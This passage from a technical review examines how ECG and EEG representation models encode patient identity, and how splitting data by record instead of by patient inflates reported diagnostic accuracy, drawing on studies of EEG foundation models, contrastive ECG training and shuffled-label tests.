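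The difference between trait and state labels explains much of the disagreement, but the time between paired recordings also matters. Atrial fibrillation that lasts an hour is present in two neighbouring segments but may be absent from an ECG taken 262 days later. Pairing neighbouring segments therefore preserves information about both the patient and the rhythm, whereas pairing ECGs from different days mainly preserves information about the patient. This fits Diamant and colleagues' results, in which CLOCS was better for atrial fibrillation and PCLR was better for age and sex.

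A direct test would use the same archive and encoder throughout and vary only the gap between paired recordings, from seconds to years. Researchers could then test how well the embeddings predict sex, and how well they predict atrial fibrillation among patients who have recordings both with and without it. If this explanation is right, longer gaps should weaken the prediction of atrial fibrillation but not of sex. None of these studies ran that experiment.

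Even if patient pairs clearly improved performance on chronic disease, that would not show that identity itself is useful. Many people have diabetes, and an encoder could represent its effects without telling those people apart. InfoNCE with patient pairs rewards the encoder both for representing those effects and for distinguishing patients. Ordinary clustering also uses the features that distinguish patients, so an embedding that is good for predicting diabetes may still be poorly suited to finding its subtypes. Encoders trained without patient pairs can also group recordings by person.

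### Using diagnoses to choose the pairs

Researchers who have labels can choose training pairs that give the model less reward for recognising the patient. In *Patient-Aware Contrastive Learning Preserves Per-Patient Structure in RR-Interval Representations*, Niroshana, Wimalasiri and Hettiarachchi (2026) studied paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the kind that comes and goes. They used the intervals between heartbeats, in windows of 200 beats, from 167 patients. They assigned 119 patients to training, 24 to validation and 24 to testing.

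Two windows form a pair only if they come from the same patient and show the same rhythm. The mismatches are all windows with the other rhythm, including the patient's own. The loss leaves out other patients' windows with the same rhythm, so it neither pulls them towards the pair nor pushes them away. In the earlier example, it would push A's two recordings apart but would not push A's fibrillation recording away from B's. The method keeps each patient's recordings of one rhythm together but, unlike PCLR, does not directly reward the encoder for telling patients apart.

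Linear classifiers on the frozen embeddings had an AUC of 0.989, with a standard deviation of 0.003 over five training runs. Supervised contrastive training, which pairs all windows with the same rhythm regardless of patient, scored 0.983 ± 0.009, and an encoder trained with an ordinary classification loss scored 0.980 ± 0.012. The improvements over these baselines, 0.006 and 0.009, are each smaller than the baseline's standard deviation, although Niroshana and colleagues write that they are larger. All runs used the same 24 test patients, so the standard deviations don't reflect how much the scores would vary with other patients.

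They attribute the improvement to how consistently the encoder represents each patient's normal rhythm. They measure this consistency by cohesion, the average cosine similarity between a patient's embedding and the centre of that patient's embeddings for the same rhythm.

| Training | Cohesion, normal rhythm | Cohesion, fibrillation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same patient and rhythm | 0.850 | 0.846 | 0.989 |
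| Same rhythm, any patient | 0.800 | 0.921 | 0.983 |
| Ordinary classification loss | 0.772 | 0.955 | 0.980 |

The AUC rises with cohesion for normal rhythm but falls as cohesion for fibrillation rises, and three methods are too few to establish either relation. Cohesion also measures only how tight each patient's group is, whereas a classifier for new patients needs the difference between the two rhythms to point in a similar direction in different people.

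All three methods benefited from removing part of the patient's identity before training. Niroshana and colleagues rescaled each patient's intervals using the median and spread of an hour of that patient's normal rhythm. This removes much of the difference between people with fast and slow hearts, but it requires an hour of recording known to be normal from each new patient. The training method also needs windows of both rhythms from every patient in a batch, so it suits state labels but can't be used in this form for a diagnosis that each patient either has or lacks throughout.

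An older design keeps some personal traits but represents them by group. *CROCS* (Kiyasseh, Zhu and Clifton, 2020) assigns a learned point in the embedding space, called a prototype, to each combination of disease, sex and age group. Training pulls an ECG most strongly towards the prototype that matches on all three, more weakly towards prototypes with the same disease but a different sex or age group, and not at all towards those for other diseases. A further term makes the distance between two prototypes of the same disease grow with the number of attributes on which they differ. Training therefore pulls an ECG from a woman in her sixties towards those of similar women with the same disease, but not specifically towards her own other ECGs.

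Kiyasseh and colleagues developed the method on Chapman and on PTB-XL, a collection of 12-lead ECGs from 18,885 patients. They report that it clusters ECGs better than an earlier method, deep transfer clustering. It does this by assigning each new ECG to the nearest prototype. Because the researchers define the prototypes in advance, the method can sort ECGs by known disease but can't reveal a new disease.

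Youssef and Singla (2026), in *Pathology-Aware Multi-View Contrastive Learning for Patient-Independent ECG Reconstruction*, go further and treat anatomy as a nuisance variable. They pair any two PTB-XL segments that share at least one diagnosis, whether or not they come from the same patient. In the test data, the average share of a segment's ten nearest neighbours with the same diagnosis rose from 0.083 for the cleaned waveforms to 0.837 for the embeddings. Each ten-second ECG supplies several segments with the same diagnosis, so some of these neighbours may come from the same recording. Excluding the patient's own segments from the count would show how much of the grouping crosses patients.

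The goal was to reconstruct five chest leads from three measured ones. Adding the embedding to the waveform reduced the average error from 0.092 to 0.082 millivolts in patients not used for training. The paper also reports an error 76% below that of an earlier method, but the two sets of results can't be on the same scale, because such a reduction would have raised *R*² from 0.71 to about 0.98, and the reported value is 0.75. The reduction of about 11% from adding the embedding is more credible, but it does not show that anatomy is dispensable, because the reconstruction network still received the waveforms, which depend on the patient's chest and heart.

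Pairing by diagnosis makes subtypes harder to find. If a disease has two unknown forms, the loss pulls them together because they have the same label, just as patient pairing pulls together a person's normal and abnormal rhythms. The method of Niroshana and colleagues does not pull patients together this way, but it also does not train the encoder to place two patients with the same form of a disease near each other.

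## Patient identity in EEG foundation models

Training on pairs of recordings from the same patient rewards an encoder for recognising people, so its embeddings are expected to group by person. EEG foundation models offer a better test of whether this happens without such a reward. LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE, three models with public weights, were trained to fill in masked parts of recordings, without patient labels or any requirement to tell people apart.

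An encoder may still predict the hidden parts more accurately if it represents stable features of the recording that differ between people, such as the overall voltage and the balance of slow and fast activity. These features are similar in the hidden and visible parts because both come from the same head, electrodes and session.

### Three models and four small datasets

Lin and colleagues use the term "Identity Trap" for the problem that a good diagnostic score may reflect personal traits instead of disease. They looked for it in the embeddings of three models, LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE. LaBraM was trained on about 2,500 hours of EEG. It predicts a code for each hidden piece of the signal, and a decoder turns that code into the strength and phase of each frequency. CBraMod was trained on about 9,000 hours from a single clinical archive and reconstructs the hidden voltages by minimising the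 squared error. REVE was trained on about 60,000 hours from 25,000 people and minimises the absolute error instead.

The team chose four datasets based on whether the label is a state or a trait and whether earlier research had established an EEG marker for it, meaning a change that recurs across people with that label. Mental arithmetic, for example, alters theta waves (4–8 Hz) at the front of the head and alpha waves (8–13 Hz) at the back, and Alzheimer's disease slows and weakens the alpha waves.

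| | Established marker | No established marker |
|---|---|---|
| State label | Rest or mental arithmetic, 36 people | Rested or sleep-deprived, 36 people |
| Trait label | Alzheimer's disease or healthy, 65 people | High or low self-reported stress, 17 people |

Three people in the stress dataset had recordings with both labels, so analyses that need a fixed label use the other 14.

Linear classifiers on the frozen embeddings, tested on new people, had balanced accuracies of 0.71 to 0.76 for arithmetic and 0.75 to 0.81 for Alzheimer's disease. For sleep deprivation and stress, they did little or no better than guessing. A simple classifier using standard spectral measurements reached 0.85 on arithmetic, so the recordings contain information about the task that the embedding classifiers did not fully use. On Alzheimer's disease, the foundation models beat the spectral classifier (0.59), but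 small networks without pretraining scored 0.77 to 0.79.

### Variation between people

The table shows how much of the variation among five-second windows is between people and how much is between labels, before and after fine-tuning, which trains the whole network on the labels. The ranges cover the three models.

| Dataset | Patient fraction, frozen | Patient fraction, random data | Patient fraction, fine-tuned | Label fraction, frozen | Label fraction, fine-tuned |
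|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 27–30% | 2.1% | 45–60% | 1.1–1.8% | 2.6–9.7% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 46–59% | 0.7% | 79–82% | 4.6–6.6% | 5.2–13.3% |
| Sleep deprivation | 31–39% | 0.8% | 49–51% | 0.5–2.2% | 0.3% |
| Stress | 18–21% | 0.3% | 53–81% | 1.4–2.9% | 2.2–2.6% |

In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the frozen patient fraction was 13 to 89 times the value for random data. These ratios are a poor measure of how strongly identity affects the embeddings. With *S* people and *N* windows, random data give a fraction of about

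$$\frac{S-1}{N-1}$$

so the ratio grows when the same people contribute more windows. The stress dataset has the lowest patient fractions but ratios of 63 to 71, while the arithmetic dataset has higher fractions and ratios of only 13 to 15.

Random data are also a weak baseline, because the patient fraction includes session effects such as drowsiness and electrode contact. Session effects may help explain why the fractions are highest in the Alzheimer's dataset, which has one recording per person. The sleep dataset is better evidence of lasting differences between people, because it includes recordings of the same people rested and after 24 hours without sleep, and the patient fraction was still 31 to 39%.

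Patient identity explains far more of the variation than the label does, but in ten of the 12 combinations it explains less than half of the total. Most of the rest is variation between windows from the same person. If identity explained 30% of the variation and the other 70% were noise, then under the additive model of distances, the expected squared distance between two windows from different people would be only about 1.4 times that between two windows from the same person. A window could easily be closer to one from a different person than to another from the same person, though averaging many windows per person would reduce this overlap.

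This may help explain an apparent contradiction in *NeuroShield* (2026), which presents a model built specifically to identify people by their EEG. In its tests, LaBraM without further training had an equal error rate of 47%, barely better than guessing, and fine-tuning reduced it to 31%. A linear probe's task is easier because the probe is trained on labelled windows from the same people it is later tested on.

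### Identity in the early layers

All three encoders are transformers, which process a recording in a series of blocks. Lin and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify the person from the embeddings at each of eight depths. They put each person's windows in order, cut the sequence into five stretches, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The probe's accuracy rose to between 0.55 and 0.99 within the first two or three blocks, compared with less than 0.1 for guessing.

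They conclude that the encoder "actively amplifies" subject identity, but later blocks can only make identity information already in the input easier for a linear classifier to use. Probe accuracy for the diagnostic labels did not rise in the same way. For arithmetic, it was about the same at every depth. For Alzheimer's disease, it peaked at 0.78 to 0.83 about a sixth of the way through the encoder, then fell slightly.

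*DEFT* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a linear probe could identify people from raw EEG and from the embeddings of four foundation models, including LaBraM and CBraMod. On an emotion dataset, balanced accuracy was 0.23 from raw EEG and 0.56 to 0.86 from the embeddings. On a speech dataset, it rose only from 0.24 to between 0.27 and 0.35. Pretraining can therefore make identity much easier to decode, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the dataset.

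The raw signal may also be an unfairly weak baseline. A linear probe trained on raw voltages cannot calculate the power at each frequency, because power depends on the square of the voltage. A probe trained on each person's power spectrum might identify people about as well as the embeddings do.

Patient-identification accuracy also depends on the probe. For CBraMod on the arithmetic data, Lin and colleagues report 71% with one linear classifier and 93% with another. Such accuracies are therefore hard to compare unless the classifier and the data split are the same.

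### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning raised the patient fraction in all 12 combinations, by 10 to 63 percentage points. The label fraction rose by 0.6 to 8.4 points in the six combinations with an established marker and changed by −1.9 to +0.8 points in the other six. Lin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens whichever directions already vary most in the frozen embeddings. Patient identity is prominent in every dataset, but the label is prominent enough to be strengthened only where an established marker exists.

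The contrast between datasets with and without a marker is suggestive. The two ranges of change overlap slightly, although the paper states that they do not, since one combination with a marker gained 0.6 points and one without gained 0.8. The reported *p*-value of 0.0022 was calculated by treating the 12 combinations as separate observations, although they come from only four datasets.

Comparing the two trait labels with randomly assigned labels supports the same conclusion. In the fine-tuned stress embeddings, the real label explained 2.2 to 2.6% of all variation, less than the roughly 4 to 6% that a random label would explain on average. For Alzheimer's disease, the diagnosis explained 5.2 to 13.3%, compared with a little over 1% for a random label.

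The rise in the patient fraction is harder to interpret because it does not necessarily mean that the model has learned more about individual identity. With a trait label, every window from one person has the same correct answer, so fine-tuning trains the network to treat those windows alike. If their embeddings move closer together, the patient fraction rises even if the distances between people stay the same. This would fit the especially large increases on the stress data, although the patient fraction also rose for both state labels.

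The increase may also have a technical cause. In a related analysis, Lin and colleagues pooled the embeddings of test patients from five separately fine-tuned copies of a model. All of each person's windows come from one copy, so any difference between copies would count as a difference between people. If the variance fractions come from embeddings pooled in the same way, this would inflate the increase. Calculating the fraction within each copy and then averaging would show whether it did.

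In the paper's results, fine-tuning improved diagnostic accuracy over the frozen embeddings in only three of the 12 combinations, and the largest gain was 3.4 percentage points.

### The 1/f background

An EEG's power spectrum shows how strong the signal is at each frequency. Slow activity is the strongest, and power falls roughly in proportion to $1/f^{\chi}$, where *f* is the frequency. Rhythms such as alpha waves appear as narrow peaks on top of this smooth background. For each electrode, Lin and colleagues fitted

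$$\log_{10}\mathrm{PSD}(f)=b-\chi\log_{10}f+\sum_{n}G_n(f)$$

where PSD is the power at each frequency, *b* sets the overall level of the background, $\chi$ sets how steeply it falls, and each $G_n$ is a bell-shaped peak.

They had reason to suspect that the background identifies people. In a 2020 study they cite, Demuru and Fraschini found that the background's level and slope identified people more accurately than power in the standard frequency bands did, and stayed consistent whether people's eyes were open or closed.

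To remove the background, the team divided the signal's amplitude at each frequency by the fitted background amplitude, kept the phases unchanged and converted the result back to voltages. They then ran the altered recordings through the frozen encoders and trained new probes to identify the person. The table gives the probes' accuracy before and after the background was removed.

| Dataset | LaBraM | CBraMod | REVE |
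|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 87.6% → 69.2% | 92.6% → 73.7% | 99.0% → 98.8% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 88.3% → 77.4% | 92.8% → 82.6% | 99.3% → 99.4% |
| Sleep deprivation | 78.9% → 61.0% | 86.1% → 69.0% | 95.6% → 94.4% |
| Stress | 67.3% → 58.2% | 73.5% → 64.2% | 92.6% → 92.6% |

For LaBraM and CBraMod, removing the background lowered identification accuracy by 9 to 19 percentage points on every dataset, while removing the peaks changed it by less than one point. The background therefore helps identify people, but most of the identifying information survives without it, since a probe can still pick the right person out of 36 about 70% of the time.

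These results show an association between the background and identity in the embeddings, but they don't establish that the models recognise people by the background. Dividing by the fitted amplitude removes the overall level *b* as well as the slope, and the level at each electrode may depend on its contact with the skin. It also produces signals with unusually strong fast activity, unlike anything in the training data, and LaBraM and CBraMod might represent these signals less well. Removing the peaks is only a partial control for this, because it alters the signal far less. However, the accuracy of the Alzheimer's classifiers changed by no more than about three points when the background was removed, so the encoders had not stopped working altogether.

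REVE's results don't show that it ignores the background either. If an embedding contains several cues to identity, removing one cue may not change the probe's results. The models also differ in many other ways, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues propose a more direct test in which the background is removed before pretraining to see whether the resulting model represents identity less strongly.

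Some separate evidence suggests that reconstruction favours the strongest parts of the spectrum. In *Spectral Considerations on Unsupervised Time-domain EEG Representation Learning with Deep Networks*, Aquilué-Llorens, Puigseslloses and colleagues (2026) trained three autoencoders on artificial signals made of ten frequencies. All three learned the slow frequencies first when strength fell with frequency, as it does in EEG, but only one did when all ten were equally strong.

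A network with REVE's design learned the frequencies in no particular order. But the smaller of two pretrained REVE models distinguished artificial patient groups slightly less well when the groups differed at around 30 Hz than at around 10 Hz. Aquilué-Llorens and colleagues did not separate the background from the peaks or test whether the embeddings identify people. Their results therefore support only the first half of the explanation, that training favours strong components, and not the second, that those components make a person recognisable.

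### Linking a known person, describing an unknown one

*Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (Tai, 2026) treats EEG embeddings as a privacy problem and distinguishes two attacks. The first links a new embedding to a known person, which requires earlier recordings from that person. The second infers characteristics of someone the attacker has never encountered, and its success doesn't mean the attacker can identify that person.

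To test linking, Tai used windows from 20 people and matched each new window to the person with the nearest average embedding. The match was correct 95% of the time with the BIOT encoder, 76% with LaBraM and 47% with EEGPT, compared with 5% for guessing. The known and new windows came from the same run of the experiment, so the electrodes had stayed in place.

With LaBraM on sleep recordings from 13 people, the match was correct only 20% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. The lower accuracy could be because those recordings used two EEG channels instead of 16, or because brain activity changes greatly between sleep stages. Identity does not dominate every EEG embedding to the same degree.

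For the second task, Tai trained decoders on some people to predict power spectra from embeddings, then tested them on other people. With the same three encoders, the correlation between predicted and true spectra was 0.28 to 0.40 higher than when the decoders used random or shuffled embeddings. A classifier using LaBraM embeddings of sleep recordings also recognised five sleep stages in new people with a balanced accuracy of 0.51, compared with 0.20 for guessing.

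Tai then tested whether different encoders represent the spectrum in similar ways. Using only the training patients, Tai fitted a linear map from one encoder's embeddings to another's, then applied the second encoder's spectrum decoder to the mapped embeddings of new people. Correlation rose by 0.24 to 0.44 in all six directions between BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT, so these encoders share some information about the spectrum despite their different designs and training data.

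Both tasks matter in the search for disease subtypes, because linking corresponds to a cluster of one person's repeated recordings and describing corresponds to a cluster of different people with similar spectra. The transfer between encoders suggests that finding the same cluster with a second foundation model is weak evidence that the cluster reflects a disease, since both models may encode the same personal traits.

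### Brain scans and the case for keeping identity

Lin and colleagues draw a comparison with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In 2015, Finn and colleagues showed that people can be told apart by their patterns of connectivity, meaning which brain regions tend to be active together. Mantwill and colleagues reported in 2022 that the individual connections that distinguish people do not overlap with those that predict behaviour. If EEG embeddings were organised in the same way, one could discard much of the information that identifies a person without losing the information needed for a diagnosis. The MRI findings make this plausible, but they cannot show where a trained EEG encoder stores either kind of information.

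Other researchers consider person-specific information in EEG embeddings an advantage. *EEG Foundation Models for BCI Learn Diverse Features of Electrophysiology* (2025) reports clear differences between participants on a t-SNE map of a pretrained model's embeddings, and suggests that representing these differences probably helps the model handle new people. *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* (2026) argues that a useful EEG model should be "subject-sensitive rather than subject-agnostic".

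The argument is reasonable for traits such as brain health, as it is for patient pairs in ECG training, but a t-SNE map can't show that personal features improve predictions. That requires comparing predictions with and without the personal information. Lin and colleagues made this comparison for mental arithmetic, which is a state rather than a trait, and found that removing the personal information improved accuracy with all three models.

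### From EEG to ECG

The audit by Lin and colleagues uses four datasets, one for each combination of criteria, with only 17 to 65 people in each. The arithmetic and sleep datasets, for instance, differ in participants and equipment as well as in whether a marker exists, so a second dataset of each type could change the pattern. The finding that identity explains more variation than the label is better supported, because it holds for all three models on every dataset.

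Masked ECG models probably also represent identity, even without any patient pairs. The hidden and visible parts of an ECG come from the same heart, chest and electrodes, so the shape of one beat helps a model fill in the next. The effect could be considerably larger or smaller than in EEG models, though. A resting heartbeat repeats far more regularly than an EEG, which would reduce the variation within each person and raise the patient fraction. But some heart conditions change the signal much more than mental arithmetic changes an EEG. A recording with many premature ventricular beats might have a large label fraction even in a model that represents identity strongly.

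The results for the 1/f background are the least likely to carry over to ECGs, because much of the difference between people's ECGs is in the shape of the waves. The equivalent experiment for a frozen ECG encoder would change one input feature at a time, such as heart rate or QRS width, and measure how much worse a probe becomes at identifying the patient.

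## How repeated recordings inflate diagnostic accuracy

If an encoder's embeddings capture the patient's identity, a classifier trained on them can appear to diagnose a disease when it only recognises people. Whether researchers notice depends on how they split their data. A record-wise split randomly assigns recordings, or short segments of them, to the training and test sets, so most people end up in both. A patient-wise split keeps all of a person's recordings in the same set.

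### Recognising the person and recalling the diagnosis

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with four people who each walk at a constant speed. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person contributes ten records. If one record from the slower healthy person is in the test data and the other nine are in the training data, the classifier can match it to nine records at exactly 0.4 metres per second, all labelled healthy, and classify it correctly. It can score 100% by doing this for all four people, even though it has learned only each person's speed and diagnosis.

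With a patient-wise split, the classifier has to diagnose a person whose walking speed is absent from its training data. Saeb and colleagues expect about half the answers to be right, because a rule that slow walkers are ill misclassifies the slower healthy person and the faster patient. A nearest-neighbour classifier would get all four people wrong, because healthy and ill people alternate when ordered by speed.

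The team then simulated data in which they could vary how much people differ. The value of feature *n* in record *r* from person *p* was

$$x_{prn}=a\,y_p+b\,u_{pn}+c\,v_{prn}+d\,e_n$$

Here $y_p$ is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, $u$ is a random number fixed for each person, and $v$ is a random number that changes with every record. The last term is the same for everyone. This is essentially the additive model of distances, with a disease offset, a patient offset and noise. Each simulated dataset had 4 to 32 people with 100 records each, ten features and a disease effect of *a* = 0.5.

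In an extreme case, with *b* = 2 and *c* = 0, all 100 records from one person are identical, so a classifier tested record-wise only has to find a copy in the training data. On new people, even the best possible rule would be wrong about 21% of the time, because variation between people makes the two groups overlap.

Saeb and colleagues used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. With few people, increasing *b* hardly changed the record-wise error but sharply raised the patient-wise error. When they tested each classifier on ten more simulated people, the patient-wise estimate was close to the true error, while the record-wise estimate was far too low. The gap narrowed as the number of people grew, because individuals are harder to tell apart in a larger group.

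The real data show accuracy inflated for a slightly different reason. Thirty people carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying, walking and using stairs, which gave 10,299 records. The record-wise error was about 2%, even with only two people. The patient-wise error was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with 30. Each person's activity changes between records, so recognising the person doesn't reveal whether they are sitting or walking. The classifier must have benefited from examples of how the same person sits and walks. Only the simulation demonstrates inflation from linking a person's identity to a diagnosis.

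Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical predictions, and found that 28 had split their data record-wise. The median reported error was 5.6% in those papers and 13.0% in the papers that split it patient-wise. The papers studied different diseases, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

### Objections to the patient-wise split

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) combines responses from two reviewers of Saeb et al. with a reply from the original team. Max Little objected that people often differ so much that leaving someone out removes part of the pattern linking the features to the disease. He argued that the classifier then underfits, missing patterns it could have learned, and the patient-wise error is too high. He also argued that a record-wise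 split is valid if every record is an independent draw from a mixture of people.

A record-wise split gives a valid estimate of accuracy on further records from the same people. A clinic that diagnoses new patients needs an estimate that includes errors caused by differences between those patients and the people in the training data. Saeb and colleagues argued that, in a small group, a record-wise split would let a classifier diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses, because nose length could identify people whose diagnoses were already in the training data.

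Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, argued that the split should match the intended use. A model for new patients needs a patient-wise split, and a model for new hospitals needs a split that holds out whole hospitals. A model that predicts the future state of a known patient can train on that patient's earlier recordings, but the test recordings must come later. A random split would let the model train on recordings made after the ones it is tested on.

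Models for known patients also need to be compared with a strong baseline. Allgaier and Pryss studied seven sets of health questionnaires that people filled in repeatedly on their phones, in *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning*. Ignoring which user an entry came from inflated the performance estimates. Predicting that a user would repeat their last answer worked reasonably well, and sometimes better than the model.

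### Shuffling diagnoses between people

Given Little's objection, a gap between the splits could mean either that record-wise accuracy is too high or that patient-wise accuracy is too low. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) proposed a test that directly measures how much record-wise accuracy is inflated.

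The test starts with a record-wise split. The researcher shuffles the diagnoses between people while keeping each person's records together. If a healthy man receives the label "Parkinson's", so do all his records in both the training and the test data. The researcher trains a new classifier on the shuffled labels, measures its AUC on the test records and repeats the procedure many times. The shuffled labels have nothing to do with disease, so a classifier can consistently beat an AUC of 0.5 only by recognising people.

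The *p*-value is the share of shuffles whose AUC is at least as high as the AUC from the real labels. If it is small, the classifier has learned something about the disease as well as about the people.

*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017) reports results from mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. The analysis used 11 men with the disease and 11 of the same ages without it, each with at least 100 records. For voice recordings, a classifier trained on the real diagnoses (AUC 0.952) did no better than classifiers trained on shuffled ones (median AUC 0.954, *p* = 0.58). For a screen-tapping task, the real diagnoses gave better results than nearly all the shuffled ones (*p* = 0.014).

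Voices may still contain signs of Parkinson's disease despite this result, because when identity alone gives an AUC of 0.95, a modest disease signal can raise it only slightly. But the team also found no disease signal in the voice features with a patient-wise split (*p* = 0.72), even when they repeated the analysis with 240 people. The identifying features need not be biological. Chaibub Neto and colleagues note that background noise and the distance between mouth and phone could distinguish people who always record themselves in the same way.

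One of their simulations also bears on Little's objection. It follows the kind of model he proposed, in which each person's records vary independently around a personal average, and the disease has no effect. The AUC was 0.89 with a record-wise split and 0.43 with a patient-wise split. Underfitting can't explain an AUC of 0.89 when the disease doesn't affect the data. Little was partly right about the tapping data, though. With 22 people, the patient-wise results varied greatly from one split to another, and they improved considerably with 290 people, still split by patient.

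The test as Chaibub Neto and colleagues describe it requires a trait label. It also shows only that identity is sufficient for a high score, not that the classifier trained on real diagnoses relied on identity. It is still more informative than a probe for identity. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, a record-wise classifier identified every child correctly from movement data. This established only that identity was readable, so the researchers also shuffled the diagnoses.

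### Diagnoses from segments of EEG

In a recent example, *From Theory to Application* (2025) reports fine-tuning LaBraM, an EEG foundation model, on five-minute resting recordings from graduate students in Taiwan, labelled with a stress questionnaire. According to Lin and colleagues, balanced accuracy reached 0.9047 when the same students were on both sides of the split. This was the best of four random splits, and the worst gave 0.67.

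When Lin and colleagues kept the students separate, no model was clearly better than guessing. LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE scored between 0.43 and 0.50. Lin and colleagues write that conventional classifiers fell in the same range, but their results for those classifiers go up to 0.545.

Recognising individual students could plausibly explain the earlier score, because most students had the same label in all their recordings. However, the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the two teams analysed different selections of recordings. *From Theory to Application* used 71 recordings labelled "normal stress", whereas Lin and colleagues used only 70 recordings across all labels.

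Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, made a closer comparison, using the same features and type of classifier with both splits. One dataset had 121 children, about half with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The other had 149 adults, two-thirds with Parkinson's disease. On both datasets, balanced accuracy fell by about 35 percentage points when the people in the test set weren't in the training data. Aggul had standardised each channel within each person, so differences in overall voltage can't explain the drop.

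The problem also occurs outside EEG. In *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data*, Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger used 623 hops by 72 people who had had knee surgery to predict who feared another injury. The table shows the results of one of their ten classifiers alongside the EEG results.

| Label | People | Measure | Record-wise | Patient-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress (three foundation models) | 17 or 18 | balanced accuracy | 67–90% | 43–50% |
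| ADHD | 121 | balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Parkinson's disease | 149 | balanced accuracy | 92.0% | 56.2% |
| Fear of injury | 72 | accuracy | 91% | 66% |

Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, reused two published neural networks without changing them. One classified two-second EEG segments from 49 people with Alzheimer's disease and 49 who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. The other detected seizures in 14 people with epilepsy. For both networks, including segments from the same person in the training and test sets led to strongly overestimated performance on new people. Seizure labels describe a temporary state, so the seizure result resembles the activity data more than the diagnosis of Parkinson's disease.

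Brookshire and colleagues surveyed 63 papers that applied deep learning to EEG and found that most had split the data by segment. They included in that majority papers that described cutting recordings into segments but didn't mention keeping different people in the training and test sets. Some of these papers may have done so without reporting it, so the true share could be lower.

### Overlapping signal and familiar people

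A record-wise split can inflate accuracy even if the model does not recognise the person, because training and test segments may contain some of the same signal. Aggul's two-second windows overlapped by half, so each shared one second of EEG with each of its two neighbours. The random split put 80% of the windows in the training data, which gave a test window a 96% chance of having at least one neighbour there.

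*Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (Subramanian, 2026) separated these effects by removing the overlap in stages. It used 306 recordings of the forces under people's feet as they walked, taken from 165 people, some of whom had Parkinson's disease. The models received 1.28 seconds of signal and forecast a third of a second shortly afterwards, but did not diagnose disease. The forecast error is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the training data.

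| Model | Random windows | No shared signal | New people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU (a recurrent network) | 0.1227 | 0.1393 | 0.1961 |
| MLP (a plain feed-forward network) | 0.1460 | 0.1572 | 0.1755 |
| Transformer | 0.1442 | 0.1598 | 0.1763 |

In the middle column, training and test windows can come from the same recording but never share a measurement. For the GRU, removing shared signal accounts for 23% of the total rise in error, and testing on new people accounts for the other 77%. For the transformer, the two steps contribute about equally. Of the three models, the GRU has the lowest error with random windows and the highest with new people, so a record-wise split would have led a researcher to choose the wrong model.

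The last step removes both the person and the recording, so it doesn't show which of them matters. To separate the two, Subramanian used the 54 people who had at least two recordings. The GRU's error was 0.1556 when its training data included another recording from the test person and 0.2177 when it included none. The error fell by less for the MLP (0.0247) and the transformer (0.0232). Training on the same person therefore helps even when no part of the test recording is in the training data, although two recordings from the same visit could still share equipment and footwear.

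Subramanian also checked whether the models' internal representations identified people. For the GRU, the nearest neighbour from another recording belonged to the same person 20.9% of the time, compared with a nominal chance level of 0.9%. But the result was not statistically significant for any model when each person counted equally, possibly because a minority of people accounted for most of the matches. A baseline that repeats the last measurement matched people 14.3% of the time and gained almost nothing from the easier splits. The forecasts show that familiar people are easier to predict, but the study doesn't establish that the networks predict them better by storing their identities.

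### Heartbeats from familiar patients

In ECG research, *Robust ECG Classification under Patient-Wise Evaluation* warns that standard splits can give overly optimistic results. For example, *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) tested the same type of neural network with two different splits of the MIT-BIH heartbeats, the collection that Vazifeh and Fleischer mapped. The network found 90.0% of the supraventricular ectopic beats and 87.5% of the fusion beats with a random split, but only 9.7% and 0.5% with a patient-wise split.

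These are state labels, which can vary between beats from the same patient, so recognising the patient can explain only part of the difference. A classifier that recognised the woman in recording 232 and called all her beats supraventricular would find about half of all supraventricular beats. No patient has mostly fusion beats, so a classifier that gave every beat its patient's most common label would find none of them. The 87.5% for fusion beats must come largely from matching them to other fusion beats from the same person.

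The patient-wise figures also have a weakness, because a few recordings supply most of the beats in some classes. *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* (2026) lists the standard split, which puts 22 recordings in each half. Nearly all the fusion beats come from recording 208, in the training half, and recording 213, in the test half. The 0.5% therefore mainly reflects a failure to generalise from one person's fusion beats to another's. Similarly, recording 232 supplies roughly two-thirds of the supraventricular beats in the test half.

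The standard division does not separate all patients, because recordings 201 and 202 come from the same man and it puts one in the training set and the other in the test set. *TransECG-SSL* (2026) avoids this by treating the 48 recordings as coming from 47 patients. Its test set has 39,520 beats from only 16 people, and a classifier that called every beat normal would be right on 85.2% of them.

Good results on new patients within MIT-BIH, a small collection, may not carry over to other hospitals. In *Beyond MIT-BIH*, Nicolson, Lunelli and colleagues fine-tuned a foundation model on MIT-BIH and a second small collection, using a patient-wise split. The model's F1 score for ventricular ectopic beats on MIT-BIH was 0.973. They then used it to find recordings with such beats in two much larger collections. Only 50.1% of the recordings it flagged in the first collection (6,871 recordings) and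 64.8% of those it flagged in the second (706,073 recordings) contained them.

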